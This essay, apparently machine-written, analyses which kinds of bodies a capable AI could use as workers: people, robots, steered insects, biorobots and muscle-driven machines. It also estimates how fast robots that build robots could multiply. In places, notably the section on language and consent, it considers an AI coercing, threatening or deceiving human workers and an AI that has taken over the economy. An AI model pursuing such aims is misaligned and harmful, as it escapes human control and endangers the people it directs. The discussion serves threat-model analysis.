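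Simulation could give biology something like a computer's restore point. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole life cycle of a slightly modified version of the minimal cell, from copying its DNA to dividing in two. The researchers can restart the simulated cell from the same state with one thing changed, which they can't do with a living cell. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that the average simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes.

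The simulation got the timing right even though some of the cell's genes still have no known function, so a model can be useful before anyone understands every part. But it averaged the behaviour of molecules instead of tracking each atom, and it relied on years of laboratory measurements. Simulating one 105-minute cycle took six days, about 80 times as long as the cycle itself. A human body has roughly 30 trillion cells, most of them much larger and more complicated. An AI wouldn't have to simulate them all to diagnose a weak grip, but it would need to know which ones it could leave out.

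### Debugging by a far more capable AI

A far more capable AI could plausibly remove much of the difficulty, since no law of physics prevents it from filling the gaps in knowledge and method described here. These gaps are the missing language Lazebnik complained about, the unexplained genes and the misleading analysis of the chip with techniques used to study brains.

Even with better understanding, the AI would still have to measure each body, because genes, injuries and habits differ, and many of those measurements require scans, samples or needles. It would also have to wait for living tissue to respond, whereas a robot's new cable carries signals as soon as someone plugs it in. If a surgeon repairs a severed nerve near the elbow, about 30 centimetres from the muscles of the hand, the nerve needs some 300 days to grow back at a millimetre a day. Until then, neither the surgeon nor the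 AI can be sure how strong the grip will be.

Rare faults would also be easier to study in machines, because many identical copies could be compared. Suppose a fault occurs once in every 10,000 hours of work. A single robot working 8,000 hours a year would have it less than once a year, too rarely for anyone to study. A fleet of 10,000 such robots would have it about 22 times a day, with a log each time and thousands of healthy robots for comparison. Doctors pool records from millions of patients in a similar way, but differences between the patients make the cause harder to find.

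Identical machines can fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. People vary enough that no single disease or bad instruction is likely to disable them all at once. An AI could reduce the risk for machines by trying each update on a few robots first. It could also use several designs, but it would then have more designs to debug.

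Biorobots could share some of the machines' advantages. Laboratories already grow colonies of nearly identical cells and keep frozen samples they can return to. They also add genes that make a cell glow when a particular process switches on, which serves as a simple log. Larger bodies would be harder to standardise because chance affects how they grow. For example, CC, the first cloned cat, had a different coat from the cat she was cloned from.

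With human workers, an AI might not need to do much debugging. If someone's grip failed, the AI could give the shift to another person and leave the diagnosis to a doctor, as employers do now.

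## Giving a body a new task or a new shape

Another person can take over a shift only if they know the job or can learn it. An AI's needs would also change over time. It might want its workers to do a new task, work in a new environment, or have bodies of a different shape. People can change tasks easily, but they need equipment to work in a new environment, and they can hardly change their shape at all.

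### Learning a task and copying a skill

A supervisor can explain in two minutes which boxes go on which pallet, and a new employee will usually get it right the same morning. A skilled trade takes much longer to learn. An apprentice electrician in the United States typically trains for four or five years, including about 8,000 hours of paid work. Nobody can copy a skill from one brain to another, so a thousand new electricians need about eight million hours of practice, although they do useful work for much of that time.

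Copying a robot's skills only requires copying a file. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot controller with about five billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill 10 gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to send to another robot over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

When skills are copied from one robot to another, the second can start work at once if the two are identical. If it has longer arms or a different gripper, the same movements may miss the object. In the Google DeepMind announcement *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) writes that transferring skills between robot bodies "remains incredibly difficult".

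Ai and colleagues tested such a transfer with laundry. Most of their folding data came from a small, light robot with two arms. They then ran the controller on a pair of long, heavy industrial arms that had never folded anything, and it folded shirts successfully 80% of the time. Human operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the large robot the controller instead gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the longer arms.

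For comparison, ten expert operators tried to fold shirts by remote control with the same industrial arms, also for the first time, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. The controller therefore transferred the skill about as well as people could, but this doesn't show that it folds as well as a person with bare hands. The controller's success rate was often above 90% on tasks it had trained for, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

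*OmniAct* (Krishna, 2026) describes a controller meant to work on almost any robot arm. The controller receives a description of the arm's joints, including where they are, which way they turn and how they connect. It was trained on a million simulated robot designs. On designs and scenes that were not in its training data, it succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the best alternative and 17.8% for an older relative of π0.7. One controller can therefore already run many bodies, but it still fails more than a third of the time, even in simulation.

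A little extra training can help when a skill doesn't transfer by itself. Parada says one of DeepMind's controllers can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples. Engineers would have to do this once for each robot model and could then copy the result to every robot of that model.

Robots are also starting to learn from spoken instructions. A robot running π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when someone just asked it to, but it could when a person talked it through steps such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. Ai and colleagues then used records of this coaching to train a second program to give the same instructions, and the robot did roughly as well without the person. A new employee would have needed far less help, but the robot's training could be copied to every similar robot, while each new employee would have to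 be taught separately.

### Heat, pressure and radiation

New environments are harder for people, because the body works only within narrow limits:

| Condition | People | Machines built for it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | Cannot shed heat in fully humid air at 35°C, and struggle at lower temperatures | The Venera 13 lander worked on Venus for 127 minutes at about 460°C |
| Oxygen | Faint within minutes when air contains less than about 10% (the normal level is 21%) | Electric machines need none |
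| Pressure | Deepest working dive at sea: 534 metres | Kaikō, a remotely operated vehicle, reached about 10,900 metres |
| Radiation | A sudden dose of 4 to 5 sieverts kills about half of those who get no treatment | A clean-up robot at Fukushima had a design limit of 1,000 sieverts |

Engineers built each of these machines for its environment, and an ordinary humanoid is much less hardy. Boston Dynamics rates Atlas for temperatures between −20°C and 40°C, a range in which people with suitable clothes and enough water also work. Most lithium-ion batteries shouldn't be charged below freezing. An AI that wanted to use robots in a furnace or on the seabed would have to design new ones, which it could do, but nobody can redesign a human body for those places.

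Radiation damages electronics too. In 2017, operators had to withdraw a robot from the Fukushima nuclear plant after about two hours because its camera was failing. They estimated the radiation at 650 sieverts an hour, which would give a person a probably fatal dose in under 30 seconds.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radiation and rubble disabled several of the remote-controlled vehicles clearing radioactive debris from the roof. More than 3,000 soldiers, who became known as "bio-robots", then shovelled the debris off by hand, most of them for no more than a few minutes. Radiation can stop a circuit at once but harms a body slowly, so the men could finish their shifts. An AI that didn't care about its workers' health might use people in the same way.

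Keeping people alive in a hostile place can cost far more than powering a machine there. In 2019, NASA published prices for private visitors to the International Space Station. Life support cost $11,250 a day, food and other supplies cost another $22,500, and electricity cost $42 per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, supporting one person would cost $33,750 a day, while the 1.4 kWh that the labouring robot uses would cost $59. NASA has since raised its prices, and a robot in orbit has costs besides electricity. Robonaut 2, a humanoid that arrived at the station in 2011, developed an electrical fault and had to return to Earth for repair in 2018.

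Some workplaces on Earth need life support as well. Ventilation often uses a quarter to a half of an underground mine's electricity. A mine with only electric machines would need less fresh air, but ventilation would still have to remove heat, dust and explosive gas.

### Clutter, mud and improvised repairs

People have the advantage in places that are disorderly but not deadly. *北京人形发布通用全身控制模型* (China National Radio, 2026) reports that most humanoid prototypes are still in laboratories and exhibition halls, and that controllers trained in simulation become much less stable when a real robot carries a load or crosses uneven ground. It describes a new controller meant to fix this, which estimates the load from the electric current in the joints and plans each step around obstacles. Robots using it tidied a meeting room in one unedited take, but the room had a flat floor, and a muddy building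 site would be a harder test.

In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand, and months of commands from Earth failed to free it. A person with a shovel could probably have dug it out in an afternoon. But no person has been to Mars, and Spirit's twin, Opportunity, worked there for more than 14 years.

People are also good at repairs that nobody planned for. When a fender broke off the Apollo 17 astronauts' Moon buggy in 1972, they made a new one from maps, tape and clamps. Engineers on Earth had worked out the method overnight and explained it by radio, but the astronauts did the manual work and supplied much of the judgement. A capable AI could do the engineers' part, so people's advantage at improvised repair would last only until robots had bodies that could carry it out.

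### One body plan or many

Exercise can strengthen a human body, but it can't add a third arm. An AI that redesigned people genetically would have to wait almost twenty years for the first adults. But it could build a machine in whatever shape the job required. A person with a scythe can cut roughly half a hectare of wheat a day, while a large combine harvester can cut about a hundred times as much and also separates the grain from the straw. Amazon had more than a million warehouse robots by 2025, many of them low platforms that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker.

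The usual reply is that a general body like a human's suits a world built for people. Stairs, ladders, door handles and hand tools are all designed for human proportions, and Parada gives this as a reason to develop humanoids. A general worker can also stay busy. A combine stands idle for most of the year, while a farm labourer can mend fences after the harvest. Idleness raises the combine's cost per hectare, but evidently not enough to make farmers return to harvesting by hand.

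Davidson and Hadshar think many of the first machines in an automated economy may be humanoids, because most existing equipment is designed for human operators. They expect large gains in efficiency once AI designs new equipment without that constraint. The human shape is therefore most useful during the transition, while building a robot that can climb stairs costs less than replacing the stairs.

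People can already get the benefits of other shapes by operating excavators and forklifts. But an excavator driver mainly contributes perception and control, which are the contributions a capable AI would most easily replace.

### Insects with electrodes

Evolution has already produced bodies in millions of other shapes, and some engineers try to use them instead of building their own. In *Burst Stimulation for Sustained Locomotion Control and Autonomous Navigation*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prefer living beetles to tiny robots because small robots need intricate parts and complicated control programs, can't carry much energy, and still move less well than animals of the same size. A beetle already has legs, muscles, sensors and a nervous system that handles each step. Engineers only have to steer it, which takes a current of a few hundred millionths of an ampere.

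Researchers steer the beetle with pulses that imitate the signals it would get from its surroundings. A pulse in the left antenna makes it turn right, as if it had touched an obstacle on its left. Pulses in its wing cases make it walk forward. Le and colleagues had a computer track each beetle and apply these pulses to guide it along a wavy path 85 centimetres from end to end. In 73% of trials, the beetle reached the far end within five minutes without leaving the test area, and its typical distance from the path was 12 millimetres. A thin wire carried the pulses, which made these trials easier than work outdoors with a battery.

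The beetles respond less to repeated signals, possibly because they learn to ignore them or because the electrodes make worse contact. Splitting each pulse train into short bursts slowed the decline in turning by about 30%. The beetles also live only about three months.

Engineers can now produce steerable insects quickly. Fitting electrodes to a cockroach by hand takes about 15 minutes and a lot of skill. *Cyborg insect factory* (Lin, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotic arm that does it in 68 seconds. Because the insects vary in size, the system uses a camera and a neural network to find where the electrodes should go on each one. Stimulation turned the cockroaches by more than 70 degrees or slowed them by 68%. Four cockroaches covered 80% of an area full of obstacles in ten and a half minutes.

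How well steering works depends heavily on the equipment. In *Locomotion Control of Cyborg Insects by Charge-Balanced Biphasic Electrical Stimulation* (2024), cockroaches turned correctly 76% of the time with a simple pulse and 96% of the time with a smoother signal that alternated between positive and negative, which prevents charge from building up in the tissue. The electronics can also reduce the agility that made the insect attractive. *Fully Implanted Miniature Radio Controller Boosts Cyborg Insect Mobility in Challenging Terrains* (2026) reports that a cockroach took about 10 seconds to get through a gap, 21 with a backpack, and 8 with the controller inside its body.

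Engineers can give a steered insect a new job by adding a tool. *Paraborg* (2026) describes cockroaches that carry an injector for delivering emergency drugs. Near the target, the control program stops sending the signals that make the cockroach run, because the cockroach has to keep still while the injector fires. The cockroach only has to walk and stop, which it already does naturally.

Larger animals can learn more. *Construction, Control, and Application of Cyborg Animal* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which electrodes give a rat the sensation of touch on one side, then stimulate its brain's reward system when it turns in the correct direction. One such system, which used a camera, got its rat through a field of obstacles only 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues conclude that steered animals adapt and endure better than robots but are harder to control. The same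 signal can affect two animals of one species differently, or affect one animal differently at different times.

### Directing tissue with high-level signals

Steering a cockroach doesn't change its body. Changing the body would require some control over how cells build it. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, argues that engineers could gain this control by giving goals to tissue instead of managing its molecules. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* (Levin, 2024) arranges systems on a "spectrum of persuadability". Simple mechanisms are at one end, and someone can change them only by rewiring them. Systems with a set point, such as thermostats, come next. An engineer can change the set point and let the system reach it on its own. Animals, which can learn from rewards, are further along, and systems that can change their own goals, such as people, are at the far end.

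Levin thinks tissue is much further along this spectrum than most biologists assume. His best evidence comes from flatworms, which can regrow a whole body from a small piece. *Counting with Cilia* describes how his laboratory altered the electrical signals between a worm's cells without changing its genes. The worm grew a second head where its tail should have been. When researchers cut it again, it regrew with two heads without further treatment. The cells seem to store a target shape that researchers can change.

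Levin hopes this will lead to an "anatomical compiler". A user would draw an organ, an animal or a new kind of biorobot, and the compiler would compute the signals needed to make cells build it. If it worked, an engineer could change a body without first tracing what every gene does, which would avoid much of the difficulty of debugging evolved organisms.

The flatworm experiments support only part of this hope. Flatworm cells could already build a head, and the new signals made them build it in a different place. Getting cells to build a limb that none of their ancestors had may be much harder. Levin himself says that biologists are "extremely far" from full control over form. They can't predict whether an animal grown from a mixture of frog and axolotl cells would have legs when young, although they have sequenced both genomes.

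Xenobots, small clusters of frog cells, show how much control researchers have today. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues explain that they used computer simulations to find shapes that would probably move in an interesting way, such as forwards, and then sculpted frog cells into those shapes. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* reports that when researchers cut xenobots halfway through, the wound closed within 15 minutes and none died. But xenobots' behaviour comes from the way the tissue develops, not from a control program, as *Wetware network-based AI* (2026) points out, so engineers have no program to edit.

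Levin's laboratory has made similar objects from human cells. *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* (Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) describes anthrobots, which are at most half a millimetre wide and swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. Each grows from a single adult lung cell in about two weeks. The fastest swim at 0.05 millimetres a second and would take more than five hours to travel a metre in a straight line, but many anthrobots swim in circles.

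*The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* (Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 of 23 anthrobots damaged with a needle returned to their original shape, mostly within 20 minutes. Six recovered partly and one didn't recover. Although anthrobots have a new shape, nobody can yet give them a task as workers, and the researchers don't yet know what rules govern their movement. They also start to fall apart after four to eight weeks. They may become useful in medicine, since earlier ones helped damaged nerve tissue to heal in a dish.

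### Machines with living muscle

Another approach keeps the engineered frame and replaces only the motors with muscle. In 2016, researchers at Harvard made a swimming ray about 16 millimetres long by growing rat heart cells on a soft body with a gold skeleton. They altered the cells to contract in response to light, and steered the ray around obstacles by flashing light at its left and right sides. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a muscle actuator that grows stronger with use, as muscle does in a body.

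In 2025, researchers in Tokyo demonstrated an 18-centimetre hand that used cultured human muscle to move its fingers. It could make a scissors gesture, but it worked in liquid, and the muscle tired after about ten minutes and needed up to an hour to recover. Cultured muscle has no blood vessels, so cells deep inside a thick piece would starve. The researchers avoided this by growing thin strands and rolling them into bundles.

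Muscle loses much of its appeal outside a body, because it can repair itself only if something supplies food, oxygen and warmth, removes waste and keeps out bacteria. The body does this with a heart, lungs and an immune system, and adding all of those to a machine would mean rebuilding most of an animal. Artificial blood vessels and a tough skin could solve some of these problems, but for now motors are the better choice for a warehouse robot.

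### Language and consent

Davidson and Hadshar consider insects as a model for future machines because insects multiply so quickly, but they point out that there is no "fruit-fly-readable code". A computer can run any program that someone translates into its machine code, but nobody has a general way to describe a task so that any fly's brain can carry it out. Electrodes don't solve this, because they can only set off movements that the insect's nervous system already produces.

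Language gives people something close to such a code. A speaker can combine familiar words into instructions for a job that nobody has ever done, such as making a fender out of maps, and a stranger can follow them without surgery. Under AI-directed human labour, the AI could also correct mistakes as they happened. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and think that such advice could bring others close to that level. Words can't replace practice, though, so a novice told by an AI where to place a weld would still lack a steady hand.

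Instructions in words also differ from electrical pulses because the listener has to understand them and decide to act before the muscles move. Someone who understands an order to cut a hospital's power cable can refuse, warn the hospital or cut the wrong cable on purpose. The ability to understand instructions makes people flexible, but it also makes their work depend on their consent.

An AI could try to get that consent with pay, threats or lies about what the work was for. Forced labour has built a great deal, so an AI could use workers who obeyed unwillingly. But people who work under threat have reasons to go slowly, hide faults and escape, and guarding them takes labour too, while lies would work only until the workers found out.

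The AI could not avoid the problem by steering people like beetles, either. Doctors can already use electrical stimulation to make a paralysed hand close around a cup, but it produces only simple grips. For a skilled job such as splicing a cable, the person's brain would have to guide the fingers, and the person could still refuse.

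## Building more bodies: growth, factories and raw materials

An AI that couldn't count on people's consent would want other workers, possibly far more than exist today. How soon it could have them depends on their *doubling time*, which is how long it takes to double both the workers and everything needed to make them. For rats, that is just the rats and their food, but for robots it includes factories, mines and power stations.

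### Closure

A robot factory that has to import its chips can grow only as fast as someone delivers them. *Closure* is the share of a self-reproducing system's parts and materials that it can make without outside supply.

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself. His design has three working parts and a tape that describes them. A constructor builds whatever the tape describes, and a copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape does not need to contain a description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on without end. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before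 they divide.

Von Neumann assumed his machine could pick finished parts out of a reservoir, so his scheme solves the logic of reproduction but leaves out how the parts are made. The Columbia robots that rebuild themselves from ready-made bars also leave out manufacturing.

Cells do the manufacturing too. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can live on sugar, ammonia and a few salts, and makes all its thousands of different proteins from them. Its ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes. Yudkowsky and Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It site that ribosomes can also produce structures that aren't protein, by making proteins that assemble them. The minimal cell has lower closure than *E. coli* because it takes many ready-made nutrients from its broth. Human bodies can't make nine of their amino acids or most of their vitamins, but a farming village gets these from its crops and animals. For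 thousands of years, such villages needed little from outside.

The best-known design for a factory with high closure comes from a 1980 NASA summer study. Engineers sketched a 100-tonne "seed" that rockets would land on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and solar-powered workshops would turn these into parts and assemble them. The seed would copy itself in about a year. The engineers thought 90 to 96% of each copy's mass could come from the Moon. The remaining 4 to 10 tonnes, which they called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

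Even a small gap in closure can stop a population from doubling:

largest mass of new factories a year = mass of imported parts a year ÷ (1 − closure)

If lunar factories made 96% of each new factory's mass (96% closure), 4,000 tonnes of imports a year could support 100,000 tonnes of new factories a year, or 1,000 of them. This limit would be the same whether the Moon already had a thousand factories or a million, so growth is exponential only as long as imports grow too. Measuring closure by mass also makes the gap look easier to fill than it is, because the missing parts are light but very hard to make. Nobody has built the lunar factory or anything like it.

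Industry on Earth as a whole already has complete closure, because all its machines were made using other machines within it, but it also includes billions of people. Ajeya Cotra uses the term *self-sufficient AI* for AI with enough machinery to maintain and multiply itself without human work, and present industry is a long way from that. For example, one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each has more than 100,000 parts, and thousands of suppliers provide them. As long as an AI can buy what it can't make, low closure doesn't stop it from multiplying its robots, but it still needs the people who make the parts.

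### How fast populations have grown

If a population grows at a steady rate, its doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. The rates for living things differ enormously:

| Population | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| *E. coli* in warm, rich broth | 20 minutes |
| Fruit flies in ideal conditions | 1.2 days |
| Rats in good conditions | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Factory robots, most recent doubling | 6 years |
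| Hutterites, 1880 to 1950 | 16 years |
| All humans at their fastest, in the 1960s | about 33 years |

Davidson and Hadshar calculated the figure for flies. At 29°C, a fruit fly takes seven days to develop from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, which is 6.7 doublings. The calculation assumes that no fly dies and that food never runs short. For rats, they cite an Indian school textbook that gives a growth rate of 0.015 a day. At that rate, a population doubles in 46 days.

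The Hutterites, a Protestant community in North America, had one of the fastest natural growth rates ever recorded in people. They married fairly young, rejected contraception and had access to modern medicine. Married women had about ten children each, and the population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, a rate of 4.2% a year. About half of a population growing that fast is too young for a full day's work. A child born today won't be a working adult until the mid-2040s, and somebody has to feed and teach them until then.

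The stock of factory robots has been doubling every six years, more than twice as fast as any large human population ever has. That rate reflects how many robots companies wanted to buy, not how many manufacturers could have made. Other complicated products grew faster when demand was stronger. Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. People did much of the work, though, so these figures don't show how fast machines could multiply without human labor.

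### Two estimates for robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar try to estimate that rate, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking and steer the machines. They imagine a set of factories where machines make parts for other machines and together can reproduce the whole set, but they don't expect any single robot to copy itself.

Their preferred method compares the value of the equipment in factories with the value that the factories add to their materials each year. If a billion-dollar factory adds a billion dollars of value a year, it could in principle produce an equivalent factory in a year. For US manufacturing in 2022, the calculation is:

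$5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings ÷ $2.6 trillion of value added a year = 2.1 years

The research note gives both amounts in billions, which must be a mistake for trillions. An output of $2.6 billion would be only $200 for each of the country's roughly 13 million manufacturing workers. Trillions also fit the official statistics, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of the US economy, which was worth about $26 trillion that year. The note's summary table also inverts both of its formulas, dividing yearly output by capital and wages by the cost of a robot, but the worked calculations apply them correctly.

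Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of making equipment, and robots would have to replace it. But automatic factories could run all night, and they think this would more than offset the need to replace that labour. Better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by another factor of two to four. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

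New factories start producing before the old ones have finished duplicating themselves, which reduces the doubling time from 2.1 years to about 1.4. But equipment also wears out. If it lasts fifteen years on average, replacing it uses $0.36 trillion of output a year, which raises the doubling time to 1.7 years.

The assumption about reinvestment matters much more. In the comments on the LessWrong version of the note, Davidson says the estimate is based on putting all output into more production, whereas today only about 20% is used that way and people consume the rest. At 20%, doubling would take five times as long, or about ten years, not counting any gains from AI. An AI that had taken over might consume very little, but one that still shared an economy with people would have to leave them some of the output.

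The estimate also includes factories that make food, medicine and fuel. These account for much of US manufacturing, and their equipment couldn't easily make more equipment. The estimate leaves out mines and power stations, which usually need more capital than factories do for each dollar of yearly output. A robot industry that had to build its own mines and power stations would grow more slowly.

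The other method asks how long a humanoid would take to earn its own price. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would do six times as much work as a labourer on $40,000 a year, because it would run day and night (a factor of three) under expert direction (a factor of two):

$100,000 to make a robot ÷ $240,000 of work a year = 5 months

They reject this result as too simple. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the factory, because the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost over, say, ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would need a second factory within a year and would have to recover its cost ten times as fast. If factories and their equipment accounted for 30% of a robot's price, the doubling time would be 1.3 years. If they accounted for the whole price, it would be two years.

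Factories also take time to build, usually one or two years, although Tesla finished its first one in Shanghai in less than a year. A five-month doubling would require new factories within weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it because they assume that half the cost of a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would supply almost for free.

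This estimate assumes that the robot can do everything a good labourer does, around the clock. Xpeng's humanoid could not manage that even with screws. The estimate is also based on today's wages, which large numbers of robots would push down. Davidson and Hadshar trust it less than the one based on factories. They write in the main text that the first doublings would take about a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer for an industry that would have to include its own mines and chip plants.

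### Faster with practice

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve. The estimates are one to ten doublings for chemicals, one to two and a half for hardware, and about three for the economy as a whole. They assume that when robots become half as expensive to make, the number of robots will double in half the time.

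Fewer than 100,000 humanoids existed when they wrote. Reaching the hundred trillion that they think sunlight could support would take about thirty doublings. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three, all thirty take just under six years, about half of it spent on the first three. If the doubling time halves after every five, they take just under ten years. The total time therefore depends heavily on the starting rate and on anything that slows the early doublings, such as a shortage of chips.

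By the end of such a run, the robots would be doubling in hours or days. Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling in a Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*. But these curves deserve little trust over thirty doublings. In the most aggressive version of the calculation, where costs fall tenfold for every tenfold increase in production, the doubling time ends up at less than a second, which is too short for robots to build anything.

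The curves must therefore flatten at some point. A commenter on LessWrong gave the example of firewood. For hundreds of thousands of years, a given amount of it probably took about the same work to gather, even as people gathered more and more, until machines changed how they cut and moved it. Davidson agreed that improvement slows as a technology nears its limits, and that only research into a new approach restarts it. A highly capable AI might find such approaches quickly, but we can't tell how quickly from the historical curves, because they come from human industries.

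### The energy to make solar panels

Another commenter thought that solar power alone would rule out a doubling time of less than a year, and cited a review that put the energy payback time of panels at one to four years, depending on the type. For wind turbines in north-eastern Brazil, another study found about half a year. If panels supply all the energy for making more panels:

shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time ÷ share of the energy spent on new panels

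With an energy payback time of one year and all the energy going into new panels, the number of panels could double in 0.69 years, or about eight months. Doubling takes less than a year because each new panel starts to contribute at once. But an industry also has to make robots, chips and buildings. If a quarter of the energy went into panels, doubling would take 2.8 years.

The cited review covers fairly old panels. More recent estimates for rooftop systems range from about half a year in sunny countries to a year and a half in cloudy ones. As the commenter pointed out, storage would add to these figures, since aluminium smelters and chip factories need continuous power.

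Energy payback would also not limit growth at the start, because the first robot factories could use existing power stations. A labouring robot uses 1.4 kWh a day, so if solar panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, making enough panels for one robot takes about 500 kWh. At 20 cents per kWh, that costs $100, a thousandth of the robot's price. Energy payback would seriously constrain growth only once the robot industry needed a substantial part of the world's electricity.

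Someone replied that no law of physics requires a solar panel to take a year to produce the energy used to make it, since duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a couple of days. Duckweed captures sunlight less efficiently than a panel but takes far less energy to make. It grows at the temperature of a pond, while silicon for solar cells has to melt at more than 1,400°C. Today's cells already capture a good part of what physics allows, so most of the improvement would have to come from making panels with less energy. The person who raised the objection accepted this, and also thought that superintelligent AIs would probably get fusion power to work.

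### Whether evolution's records are limits

In their note, Davidson and Hadshar used flies and rats to set an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. They left out bacteria, which double faster but may be too simple to rebuild an economy. A reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible rate. A cheetah's speed, for example, doesn't limit how fast a robot can move.

Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but didn't accept the reader's suggestion that biology sets a lower bound. Fruit flies multiply quickly, but they only make more fruit flies. A robot industry would have to make chips, cranes and everything needed to produce them, and nothing in nature shows that a system capable of this can double in days. The true limit on its growth rate could be higher or lower than the flies' rate.

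How fast an organism can grow depends on the machinery it uses to build itself. The proteins in one *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids, and a ribosome adds at most about 20 a second to a growing chain. It therefore needs at least six minutes to make the proteins for another ribosome. No cell that relies on such ribosomes can double faster than that, but a faster assembler would have a different limit.

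Smaller robots can probably be produced faster, whatever they are made of. Small objects have more surface for their volume, so they can take in materials faster relative to their mass, and small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar expect machines to follow the same pattern, ending with microscopic ones that build things in very large numbers. The closest biological comparison for a person-sized robot is an animal of that size, which takes years to mature. Factories can already produce machines faster than that, with a car factory finishing a car every minute or so.

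### What bodies and robots are made of

Oxygen, carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen make up about 96% of a human body, and all four come from air and water. A 70-kilogram person also contains about a kilogram of calcium, 0.7 kilograms of phosphorus and four grams of iron. A humanoid robot contains steel, aluminium and plastic, which are plentiful, but also copper wire, a lithium battery, computer chips and powerful magnets.

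The magnets are the scarcest of these in relation to what the world produces. The strongest kind combines iron and boron with neodymium, one of a group of metals called rare earths, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help it withstand heat. Analysts often estimate that a humanoid needs two to four kilograms of such magnets. Assume 3 kilograms of magnets, 5 of copper and 0.2 of lithium per robot. A billion robots would then need:

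| Material | Needed for a billion humanoids | World production a year |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 3 million tonnes | roughly 250,000 tonnes |
| Copper | 5 million tonnes | 23 million tonnes |
| Lithium | 200,000 tonnes | 240,000 tonnes |

At present rates of production, making enough magnets for about a billion robots would take twelve years. Producing the lithium would take ten months, and the copper less than three months. All three industries could easily supply the first few million robots. Ten million would need about an eighth of a year's magnet production.

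Rare earths aren't especially rare in the ground, but China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply and makes over nine tenths of the strongest magnets. In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. By May, its magnet exports had fallen to about a quarter of their level a year earlier. Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week, and Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. Exports recovered over the summer. China announced wider controls in October but, after talks with the United States, suspended them for a year.

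Governments have begun to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense guaranteed MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California and is expanding its magnet production, a minimum price. In February 2026 the US government announced a critical minerals stockpile worth about $12 billion. But a new mine typically takes more than fifteen years to go from discovery to production, though much of that time is spent on finance and permits.

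An AI that needed robots within a few years would therefore depend on decisions by a small number of companies and officials. Living bodies have no equivalent bottleneck, because no company or government can cut off the supply of carbon. But machines face this shortage only because of the motors they use now. Motors can work with weaker iron-based magnets or with none, and Tesla's first mass-produced cars used motors without permanent magnets. Such motors are heavier for the same torque, which is a bigger problem in a robot's wrist than in a conveyor belt.

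Davidson and Hadshar don't expect raw materials to limit growth for long. They argue that people have historically got around shortages by using less of a material, replacing it or mining it better. But those economies took decades to double, which left time to open new mines. A robot industry that doubled every year would have much less time.

Another reason they give, in a footnote, is that the human body shows "humanoid robots" can be made from abundant materials such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. They conclude that in the long run, energy would limit how many there could be.

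At Davidson and Hadshar's figure of a hundred trillion bodies, robots with 3 kilograms of magnets each would need about 90 billion tonnes of rare earths, roughly a thousand times the world's known reserves. Human bodies would do much better but could still face shortages. They would contain 1.3 trillion tonnes of carbon, more than the whole atmosphere, and 70 billion tonnes of phosphorus, about seven times as much as the known reserves of phosphate rock. Limestone and ordinary rock contain far more of both elements, but extracting them would take more energy. Using common elements therefore postpones the limit by a long way, as Davidson and Hadshar say, but phosphorus might run short before sunlight does.

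The footnote is also evidence more about living tissue than about machines. It shows that cells can build a strong, skilful worker from common elements, but not that anyone can make a motor or a computer chip from them. If an AI soon needed workers made from air and water, the human body would be a reason to try growing them.

### A proposal to grow the workforce

A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's LessWrong note argues that biorobots belong on any list of ways AI could expand industry, because they could multiply quickly without global supply chains and would probably be easier to develop than microscopic machines made of diamond.

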